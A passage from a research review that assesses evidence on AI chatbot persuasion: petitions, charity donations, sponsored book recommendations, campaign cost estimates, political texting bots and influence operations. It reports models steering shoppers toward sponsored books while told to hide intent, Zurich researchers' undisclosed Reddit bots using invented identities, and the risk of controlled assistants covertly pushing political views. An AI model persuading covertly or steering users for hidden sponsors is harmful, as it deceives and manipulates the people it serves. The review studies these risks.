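Results were weaker for actions that required money or effort. Bonuses ranged from £0.50 to £4, and even people with the larger ones gave only about 12 pence more. In the clicking task, each click raised 3 pence for the organization, up to 100 clicks, so 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7 pence. The effect on clicking is no longer statistically significant when a single petition, about child poverty, is excluded.

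Some of the effect on signing may come from being asked to sign. The model urged people to sign, while the control group heard nothing about the petition during its conversation. No group read a short written appeal, so we can't tell how much a chatbot adds to a plain request. Trust in the researchers may also have led some people to sign, since an unknown chatbot that asks for a name and email address looks a lot like a scam.

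### Do changed opinions lead to action?

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each used in three kinds of conversation), the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

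The difference between changing opinions and getting people to act is clearest for the information prompt, an instruction to give facts about the issue. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts, but produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, while the other seven strategies averaged about 20. The best strategy, at 23.7, let the model combine all the others freely. The next best were asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them from small commitments to larger ones (20.6).

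Conditions in which people said they learned more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But the correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative.

But correlations over so few conditions are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05 over 15 conditions, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.18 over eight. Combining the two experiments narrows the interval to about −0.37 to 0.51. The results make it unlikely that effects on opinions closely track effects on signing, but a moderate relationship is still possible.

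A correlation is also hard to find when one of the outcomes barely varies. All eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by 16 to 24 points, and chance probably accounts for about a third of the variation between them. These correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign.

The information prompt's poor performance is stronger evidence because it comes from a direct comparison. About 1,000 people got each strategy in the second experiment, so a gap of four percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had also planned this comparison before collecting the data.

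Earlier research on other kinds of messages mostly didn't find this gap between effects on attitudes and effects on behavior. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reviewed 317 studies that compared versions of a message. The differences between versions were "strikingly similar" in direction and size whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The petition paper cites this review as evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior don't always match, but the review's main finding is that they usually do. The results may differ because most of the reviewed studies compared similar messages, while the petition experiments compared prompts with quite different goals. I would therefore treat the gap as likely for these prompts and petitions, but not yet as a general rule about AI.

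### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. The petition experiments seem to have persuaded some people and mobilized others. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did. Supporters had less room to move up the opinion scale, but the researchers tested whether this explained the pattern and concluded that it didn't.

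This would explain why facts about the issue did little to get people to sign. Someone who already thinks pigs suffer on farms doesn't need more evidence of it, but may never have got around to signing anything, while the same evidence might make an opponent less hostile but still unlikely to sign. A campaign may therefore need different conversations for the two groups, and an experiment that measures only opinions will miss most of what happens among supporters.

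Akbulut and colleagues also found that opinions and actions do not always change together, and that the pattern differed by subject. On public policy, their chatbot made people more willing to sign a petition than one-sided information cards did, but not clearly more willing to donate. On investing, it made them more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy, but not to ask for professional advice. On health, it changed which of two invented food supplements people preferred, without a clear effect on whether they would pay for a trial or consult an adviser.

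### Raising money for charity

In Study 4 of the expert contests, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each of the 2,888 listeners talked to Claude, a canvasser or a neutral chatbot, typically for ten minutes. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with the neutral chat, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6, a difference of 14.7 pence (plausible range 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the model, but most of the difference in donations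 came from larger gifts.

The model's prompt told it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. In the petition experiments, the information prompt, which asked for facts about the issue, did worst, and a separate prompt about the impact of each person's action won more signatures. Facts about child poverty give people a reason to care, and facts about what 50 pence buys add a reason to donate. Both results make sense if facts lead to action mainly when they are about the action itself.

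Study 4 doesn't test that explanation, because the model used only one prompt. It also had no slowed-down version of the model, so we can't tell whether writing more text gave the model its lead, as it seems to have done for opinions. Listeners' impressions don't help much either, because they rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, including ones its prompt did not call for. This may just mean they found it convincing overall.

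The task may also have suited the canvassers less than it seems. AppcoUK's 22,583 donors had given about £36.50 each on average, so its canvassers were used to asking for much more than a £1 bonus the donor had just received. A model that outperforms canvassers at getting people to give up a small windfall may not do so when people have to commit their own money.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect this time, and the model's lead had shrunk to 1.4 pence, which could be chance. The researchers had not originally planned this follow-up, and the original control group had only 341 people, so they could have missed a small lasting effect.

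Whether it matters that a persuasive effect fades depends on the action. If a donor loses interest a week later, the charity still keeps the first donation, but a monthly donor can cancel future ones.

### Choosing a book

In the shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each chose a book from a catalog of 5,495. They used either a search page or one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest.

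When a model actively promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, nearly three times the share with search. The share was still 55.5% with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. It fell to 40.7% when the researchers told the model to hide its intent, so a seller would have to give up some persuasive effect to avoid notice.

The models rarely invented facts about the sponsored books. Instead, they described these books at much greater length, linked them to the reader's tastes, and gave the alternatives short, flat descriptions or added caveats. People chose a sponsored book more often in conversations where the model played down the alternatives more. The experiment did not control which tactics the models used, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that checking the claims about a recommended product would miss much of how a model steers people toward it.

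After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no clear differences between groups. The researchers take this as evidence that the chatbot created real conviction, since people it had persuaded valued their choice as much as anyone else did. However, about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. The chatbot strongly influenced which book people picked, but there is no sign that it made them want a book more.

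When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. The 5-point drop represents roughly one in seven of the people who had kept a book the chatbot helped them choose. The researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which real shoppers can easily do.

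### When the action costs more

Two experiments outside survey sites measured more demanding actions, though neither used a chatbot to win an argument. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments with customers of a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that helped shoppers before they bought raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no live help. More people bought something, but they did not place larger orders, and the retailer's AI tools did not lead to more returns or worse ratings.

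That increase is much smaller than the shift in the book experiment. If 20 of every 1,000 shoppers would have bought something anyway, a 16.3% increase means about three more buyers. The outcomes also differ, because the book experiment measured which product people would choose when they had to choose one, while the retailer measured whether people spent their own money at all. Fang and colleagues can't separate the effect of persuasion from the benefit of getting a question answered.

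*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot with 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in China, where most families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents with access to the chatbot had booked the vaccine for their daughters or had them vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were self-reported bookings. Vaccination records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine.

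The chatbot had no clear effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. More than 70% were already willing at the start, so the chatbot seems to have led willing parents to act rather than changed the minds of reluctant ones. This may be partly because it prompted them to see a professional, since 49.1% of the chatbot group consulted one about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. But the researchers also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and those reminders alone may have led some parents to act.

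### From a signature to a vote

A persuader can get people to sign a petition only if they were already fairly close to signing, so the number of extra signatures depends on how many such people there are. The number of people close to voting will be different. We therefore can't assume that a conversation that raises petition signing by 20 percentage points will raise turnout by 20 points, or by any fixed fraction of that.

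Voting also combines two decisions: whether to turn out and which candidate to choose. Choosing a candidate takes almost no effort once someone has a ballot, so studies of opinions and stated votes, such as the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, are probably a better guide to that choice than petitions are. Turning out takes effort, and getting people to do it is more like mobilization. A reminder and a plan could get a supporter to the polls without changing any opinions, whereas a fact-heavy conversation could change which candidate a person prefers but leave them no more likely to vote.

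The biggest difference between these experiments and voting is the delay between the conversation and the action. Participants could sign or donate within minutes of talking to the model, but a voter may have weeks to forget the conversation, hear the other side or get busy with other things. In the donation follow-up, the effect was no longer detectable after four and a half months, but we don't know how quickly it faded. A campaign could shorten the delay by contacting people while they have a mail ballot at home, if they are willing to talk.

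The experiments are a better guide to petitions, small donations and online shopping, where people often act on the same screen where they were persuaded. Even for these, the experiments mostly measured what people did with a researcher's money after agreeing to take part. To learn about turnout, researchers could randomly offer voters a conversation before an election and then check public voting records, which in the US show who voted but not whom they voted for.

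## What it costs to get people into a conversation

A chatbot can persuade only the voters who agree to talk to it, and a campaign usually has to pay to find them. In early 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertising. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published their paper in 2026, and Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the range is now $48 to $75. The comparison depends heavily on one assumption about advertising, and with a more typical value, advertising is much cheaper than the chatbot.

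### Chatbots against videos and advertisements

The estimate starts from two survey experiments with 10,417 people on Prolific. The first, the tuition experiment, included 5,150 of them and compared the chatbot with a three-minute video. In the video, a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose it as a strong comparison because it had worked very well in earlier research.

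The chatbot and the video raised support by nearly the same amount, 0.36 and 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained (0.21 and 0.20 points). About two-thirds of the participants answered the follow-up.

The second experiment compared a newer version of Claude with real campaign advertisements on three issues. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of people who agreed.

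| Position | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| For transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 |

The advertisement's lead on restrooms is the only difference that chance would not easily explain. This experiment had no follow-up, so all the paper's assumptions about lasting effects come from the tuition experiment.

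For the cost estimate, Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation and a video would each have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points under survey conditions. They describe this as the effect on support for in-state tuition, but their results table gives about 7 points for that question. Five is closer to the average effect across their three questions. Using 7 would lower the estimated costs of both the chatbot and the video by about 30% and leave their ranking unchanged.

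### Three ways to find listeners

In February 2025, the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with a bot, without offering any payment. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. At a total price of $199.74, that is $3.63 per conversation, plus about 5 cents for running the model. If 5 conversations in 100 persuade someone, the campaign has to pay for 20 of them to win one person:

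cost per persuaded voter = $3.68 / 0.05 = $74

A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who tells a survey that they support the policy. Nobody measured votes.

A month later, the researchers offered a $1 gift card. They spent $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on gift cards, and 102 people typed at least one message. That comes to $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded voter. The offer roughly tripled participation, from 0.4% to 1.2% of the people reached. But most people who accepted it typed nothing, and at least 66 of them must have collected a gift card anyway.

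Only 73 of the paid conversations contained two or more statements from the listener. If only those count, the cost rises to $73 per persuaded voter, about the same as for the unpaid advertisement when shorter conversations are included.

Conversations were cheapest on Prolific, at about $2.39 each, including the participant's pay, the site's fee and computing. That works out to $48 per persuaded voter.

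All three figures are calculated as if every conversation had the full 5-point effect. But that effect comes from an experiment in which listeners typed a median of four messages. Someone who types one message on Facebook and then leaves sees at most a small part of the case. Chen and colleagues also compared transcripts and found that people on Prolific engaged more than people recruited through Meta. The two Meta figures are therefore probably too low.

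### How many people a campaign could reach

The paid offer reached 8,253 people, and fewer than 1% of them (73) had one of the longer conversations. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million such conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. These estimates may be too high, because people respond more to invitations from a university than to those from other organizations. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

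Chen and colleagues conclude that advertising is much easier to scale. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could show the researchers' video to 42 million people. But the researchers assume that the video persuades only one viewer in 2,000, so the campaign would persuade 21,000 voters. If the same 130 million adults saw it, the video would persuade 65,000, barely more than the chatbot. The video's larger audience gives it a large advantage only if it persuades a larger share of viewers outside the survey than the researchers assumed.

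### Where the $100 comes from

People who see an advertisement before a YouTube video probably pay less attention than survey participants, whom the researchers had told to watch carefully. The researchers therefore wrote to 17 academics and campaign practitioners and described a video that raised support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points in a survey. They asked what share of that effect would remain in a real campaign one day after someone saw the video as an unskippable advertisement. Twelve of the 17 replied.

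The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, the lowest. One percent of 5 percentage points is 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000. Practitioners told them that 1,000 views had cost about $50 in the 2024 campaign, which is 5 cents each, so the calculation is

cost per persuaded voter = $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

For the chatbot, they assumed that 100% of the survey effect would remain.

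They justify such a low number by noting that real campaigns often have minimal effects on voters and that experts tend to be overconfident when they predict persuasion. These are good reasons to go below 14%, but they don't explain why the advertisement should lose 99% of its effect while the chatbot loses nothing.

The choice is easier to defend as a bounding exercise, which is what the researchers call it, because someone assessing the risk from chatbots may reasonably want to know how large it could be. But $100 is close to the highest plausible price for advertising and $48 is close to the lowest for a chatbot, so comparing them doesn't show which is cheaper. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, already cites the figures without this caveat to support the point that persuasion is now, at least in theory, "dirt cheap".

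With the experts' median, the ranking reverses. The video then has an effect of 0.7 percentage points (14% of 5), and

cost per persuaded voter = $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) = $7

Advertising then costs about a seventh as much as the cheapest chatbot conversation. Its advantage doesn't depend on the median either, because the advertisement costs less than $48 per persuaded voter if it keeps a little more than 2% of its survey effect.

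The price of a view matters just as much. In Google's data, 1,000 views cost $2.70 to $8.10, far below the practitioners' figure of $50. At those prices, the advertisement would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if it kept only 1% of its effect.

The experts' discount may also be slightly too large for the video. They estimated what would remain after a day, so their answers already include a day of fading. Chen and colleagues then applied the discount to an effect that had faded for five weeks, which counts the first day's fading twice.

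### Changing the chatbot's effect

The chatbot side of the comparison is also out of date. In experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, the average effect of newer models was about 1.5 times that of campaign advertisements on tuition and 2.3 times on the minimum wage. The table shows how this would change the cost per persuaded voter, and what would happen if chatbots also lost some of their effect outside surveys.

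| Chatbot's survey effect, relative to the video's | Share that remains outside surveys | Prolific | Meta, $1 offer | Meta, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | $48 | $53 | $74 |
| 1.5 times | 100% | $32 | $35 | $49 |
| 2.3 times | 100% | $21 | $23 | $32 |
| 2.3 times | 50% | $41 | $46 | $64 |
| Equal | 50% | $96 | $106 | $147 |
| Equal | 14% | $341 | $377 | $526 |

None of these comes close to $7. To match it, a conversation on Prolific would need a lasting effect of about 33 percentage points, and a conversation from the unpaid Meta advertisement would need about 52. The most persuasive model in the later experiments had an effect of 22 points on tuition, measured immediately after the conversation.

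If advertising does cost $100, whether the chatbot is cheaper than the video depends on how much of its survey effect it keeps. A chatbot no more persuasive than the video would have to keep at least 48% of that effect with listeners from Prolific, and 74% with listeners from the unpaid advertisement. A newer model could lose more than half of its effect and still be cheaper.

If the chatbot and the video ad are instead equally persuasive and lose the same share of their effect, only their prices determine which is more cost-effective. A view of the ad costs 5 cents, while the cheapest conversation costs $2.39, about 48 times as much.

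Chatbots probably keep more of their effect than advertisements do, because someone who types a reply has presumably read at least part of the message, while an unskippable advertisement can play to someone who isn't paying attention. But the researchers didn't ask the experts about chatbots, so there is no informed estimate of how much more.

Researchers could replace the guess with a measurement by advertising a chatbot on Meta and randomly assigning those who respond to a persuasive or neutral conversation. Reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,600 people in each group, or roughly $12,000 at the unpaid trial's rate. It would be harder to get people who barely typed a sentence to answer a survey several weeks later, and doing so would probably raise the cost considerably.

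### Reach matters more than persuasiveness

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are when they should have concentrated on how many people see them. Widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary message that spreads widely therefore usually has more total influence than an excellent one with an ordinary audience.

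In the expert contests, language models moved opinions 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did, which is among the largest gaps in this research. In the Meta trials, offering people a dollar tripled the share who typed anything. The dollar therefore multiplied the number of listeners by about as much as replacing a layperson with a model would multiply the effect on each listener, though many of the extra listeners didn't say much.

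Tappin's argument is about what explains differences in influence, but a persuader may want to know where to spend the next dollar. Much of the variation in reach probably comes from luck or from audiences that took years to build, so a campaign can't simply decide to reach a hundred times more people. Doubling an advertisement's audience roughly doubles the bill, whereas a better script improves every later showing at no extra cost. The argument is also about mass influence, and a lobbyist who has to convince five committee members gains nothing from reaching a million other people.

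Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez also argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that fears about AI's effects on persuasion probably go too far. AI makes political content easy to produce, but they expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale.

The unpaid Meta trial illustrates how little the cost of running a model matters. That cost was 5 cents of the $3.68 spent on each conversation. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen from $74 to $73.

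Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to matter more where a lack of labor has held people back, as in groups too small to produce much content or monitor what others say. They also worry about states that control AI development and can build their preferred narratives into the models. These forecasts assume that people's habits stay much the same. Hackenburg and colleagues are more worried about persuasive AI overall, but they agree that AI doesn't obviously remove the limits set by people's attention and existing attitudes. They add that platforms may tighten identity checks as AI improves, which would make it harder for a persuasive chatbot to reach people.

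### When people open the chatbot themselves

All of these costs apply to a persuader who starts without an audience, but chatbots already have one. Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. According to International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news habits found that 10% of people, and 17% of those aged 18 to 24, use chatbots for news.

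A persuader who controlled such a chatbot wouldn't need to buy advertisements or gift cards. They would pay only for computing, at about 5 cents per conversation, the same as the practitioners' figure for one view of an advertisement. At equal prices, the more persuasive of the two costs less per persuaded voter, unless it loses much more of its effect outside surveys. With the 14% discount on both effects, a chatbot as persuasive as the video would also cost $7 per persuaded voter, and one with 2.3 times the effect would cost about $3.

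Scale would also be less of a problem. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 1% of them ask about a particular policy in a given week. That makes a million conversations, nearly as many as the researchers expected from showing their paid offer to half of all American adults, and more would follow the next week.

A campaign that texts voters with its own chatbot, as some reportedly do, still has to get them to reply. Those who run the popular assistants, or who can influence the people who do, could skip that step. Chen, Kalla and Le warn about malicious actors gaining control of systems that people rely on for political information. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developers themselves can decide which positions their models will argue for.

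Opening a chatbot is also different from agreeing to hear a political argument. Most people who ask for help with a spreadsheet would notice if the answer turned to immigration, and they could switch to another assistant. A persuader who wanted to stay unnoticed would have to wait for users to bring up the subject. Those users probably follow politics closely and, if Zaller is right, would be better than most at rejecting an argument that conflicts with their views.

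However, the effect of a single conversation may understate how persuasive a familiar assistant could be. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached. They note that long-term use would be expensive for a campaign, which would have to keep paying people to come back. People already return to popular assistants without being paid, and some pay to use them.

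## What is known from real use

Public accounts of AI in real politics show that few people answer a political chatbot, though some of those who do talk to it for a long time. Campaigns can count the messages they send and the replies they get, but these accounts almost never include the comparison group needed to tell whether the conversations changed anyone's vote.

### Chatbots that text voters

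During the 2026 US midterm campaigns, several firms sold chatbots that text with voters. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a person almost always writes the first text, and the model takes over once the voter replies. The campaign supplies speeches, press releases and other material. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Tom Carroll, founder of the texting firm Convos, says his firm's model discusses only this material.

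In Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor, used a chatbot from the firm Convos to contact voters the group had identified as undecided. The group said that more than 1.1 million people got texts and over 10,000 replied, according to WPR's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that these conversations took place in less than three weeks. Taylor won easily, but she might have won by as much without the chatbot.

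Other campaigns and vendors report similar rates, including Democrat Ace Parsi's campaign for Congress in West Virginia and Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains texting chatbots.

| Who reported the figures | Contacted | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, April | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector, July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
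| Vector, October | 3 million texts | 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Parsi's campaign, October | 23,000 texts | 400 | 1.7% |

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, also told KERA News that 5 to 10% of people respond. That rate is too high to fit the firm's own totals unless many people got several texts each or it includes people who only replied "stop".

These rates are close to the 0.4 to 1.2% of people who typed something to Chen and colleagues' chatbot on Meta's platforms. Because the two ways of approaching strangers were quite different, the similar results make it more believable that only about one person in a hundred will start such a conversation.

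Santalucia says that 10 to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, which would be one or two of every thousand people texted. They may not be paying attention for the whole hour, since they can answer between other things.

Vector trains its chatbots to draw out a listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing), which worked less well on Hackenburg and colleagues' paid listeners than a plain request to persuade. But a patient style might still suit a campaign better if it keeps unpaid listeners from leaving. CBS News recounts Santalucia's story of a woman who knew she was texting a "digital assistant" and, after more than half an hour, told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism. She said she had never told anyone before. A single story from a vendor can't show that the style works, but it does show that knowing the partner is a machine needn't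 stop someone from confiding in it. (Campaigns can read these conversations, which she may not have realized.)

Convos also rates each voter during the conversation, from 0 for someone who despises the candidate to 100 for someone ready to work for the campaign. A score may rise without any persuasion, because the software has gathered more information about a voter whose opinion hasn't changed.

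### How a campaign could measure its effect

If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a full conversation and 5% of them changed their vote because of it, the chatbot would have won 500 votes, or about one for every 2,200 people texted. The 5% rate comes from Chen and colleagues' cost estimate.

An experiment that texted a random half of the list and left the other half alone would need about 19 million people in each half, more than three times the population of Wisconsin, to reliably detect an effect. People who never reply would dilute the effect, so the two halves would differ by only about 0.045 percentage points.

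It would be far more efficient for the campaign to wait until people reply, then randomly give half of them the persuasive chatbot and the other half one that answers only practical questions, such as where to vote. With 10,000 repliers and public voting records, the campaign could detect a difference in turnout of about three percentage points. To learn whom people voted for, it would still have to ask them, and many wouldn't answer.

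This design measures what a conversation adds for people willing to have one. It leaves out any effect of the first text, which everybody receives. That effect is probably small too, since Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary campaign texts do little to raise turnout.

In paid experiments, saying "I'm an AI" hardly changed how much people's views moved, but those people had already agreed to stay. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* reports that Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried AI phone calls in 2024. The system called almost 1,000 voters in five minutes, and Diemer said that nearly all of them hung up within seconds, when they heard a voice call itself an AI volunteer. People hang up on ordinary recorded calls too, so this doesn't prove that the disclosure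 made them hang up. If it did, laws that require disclosure could reduce persuasion a lot by shrinking the audience, even if they have no effect on those who stay. California and North Dakota already require campaigns to identify a virtual assistant in the first message. Elsewhere, campaigns could test how disclosure affects the reply rate by including it in a random half of their first messages.

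### Voters who go to a chatbot themselves

People who ask a chatbot for help with their ballot are already paying attention to it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they use them to search for information. That is roughly a fifth of all adults, though most of their searches are presumably not about politics.

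Adam Johnson of West Virginia, one of the voters NPR interviewed, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. When he asked about immigration, it gave him several details of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record and said it had found less material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. A chatbot can therefore tell a voter more about one candidate without taking a side, because more material about that candidate is online.

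Some campaigns are trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that helps liberal candidates, describes software that tracks what chatbots tell people about a race. A candidate for the board of Denver's regional transit district found that chatbots seemed to have no record of the office. He got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. Other consultants advise candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia and Reddit.

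Haines says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. That may be true for candidates for an obscure office, who get almost no other coverage. It's less likely for a presidential candidate, about whom a model has been trained on millions of pages. Haines gives no figures for votes, so the claim doesn't show that controlling a chatbot's answers changes how people vote.

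Researchers could measure how chatbots affect votes by recruiting people who already plan to ask one about their ballot. They could randomly give some a chatbot and others a printed voter guide, then ask both groups how they voted. Paying people to answer the final survey would distort the results less than in most studies, because they would have used a chatbot anyway.

### When nobody asks the model to persuade

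Ordinary chatbot answers contain a lot of what researchers count as persuasion. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) define the title term as using persuasive techniques in everyday conversations that don't call for them. They turned 40 Reddit posts about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge into questions. In each of 6,000 conversations, a model playing the user discussed one of these questions with one of five chatbots, in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. The researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive in half of the conversations and gave it minimal instructions in the rest.

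Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched the replies for 40 techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies from chatbots with minimal instructions, compared with 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. The table shows how often three of the techniques appeared.

| Technique | Ordinary chatbot replies | Chatbots told to persuade | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
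| Logical appeal | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Framing | 34% | 53% | 5% |
| Encouraging reflection | 21% | 4% | 3% |

People on Reddit appealed more often to negative emotions and personal experience. A few used threats, which the models never did.

The figure of almost 100% is less alarming than it sounds. "Logical appeal" includes giving reasons, so a good explanation of a scientific fact can count as persuasion. Chatbots also tend to write long replies, which are more likely to contain at least one technique. The researchers checked the software against labels from two people, whose agreement on the chatbots' replies was only moderate on average across techniques, so the counts for rarer techniques are uncertain.

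Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message doesn't mean the message persuades anyone. Akbulut and colleagues' results on manipulative tactics support that caution, and the audit had no human listeners.

In its comparison of the two kinds of chatbot, the models told to persuade almost stopped encouraging people to reflect and framed issues much more often. Asking an assistant a question therefore leads to a noticeably different conversation from those in persuasion experiments, so the experiments' effect sizes may not apply to everyday use.

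Experiments show that a model can change people's views without openly arguing for anything, but that information alone may not change them. Poungpeth and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model affected the writers' own views. Macdonald (2026) describes a project by the political scientist Semra Sevi in which a deliberately neutral chatbot gave voting advice to nearly 2,900 young Americans who belonged to no party. They learned more about politics, but the advice did not lead them to adopt a party.

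The two results are compatible because only the first model favored a side. Joining a party is also a lot to expect from one conversation. The same advice might have changed what some people thought about a particular candidate, especially one they had never heard of.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

For several months, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part, using bot accounts to answer posts on Reddit's r/changemyview. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that one model inferred posters' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their histories so that another could personalize its replies. The accounts also used invented identities, including those of a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

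Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the bots reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing posters' minds. In a test using replies in the style of the same forum, OpenAI had placed the model involved, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests may understate what models can do. It's a weak sign, because OpenAI's test measured only impressions, while on the forum the posters decided whether their view had changed.

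The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation". The researchers had broken rules against bots and undisclosed AI comments, and none of the posters had consented. The moderators complained to the university and asked the researchers not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The researchers replied that a university ethics committee had approved the project, that the risk was low and that the results could help forums defend against malicious uses of AI. They dropped the study after the backlash.

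The r/changemyview experiment is still the best evidence in this section that a model can persuade people who aren't paid to listen. The posters were reading by choice, and they believed the replies came from ordinary users. However, r/changemyview is one of the few places where people ask strangers to argue with them, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model can get attention from someone who didn't ask for an argument.

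The false identities make it hard to tell how much of the success came from the model's arguments. A person who claimed to be a trauma counselor might have been more persuasive too. Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as a measure of risk, but not of how well GPT-4o argues. The comparison with humans is also weakened because ordinary users choose which posts to answer.

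A forum could repeat the test with its members' consent. Members could agree in advance that AI will write some replies over the next few months, and moderators could randomly choose which posts get one. The accounts would not need false life stories. Members who agree might be more suspicious than usual, but the results would at least show how a model compares with people who answer the same posts.

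### Covert influence campaigns

Reports on covert influence mostly describe what the people behind it produced. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on influence operations that used ChatGPT, from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads its content. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

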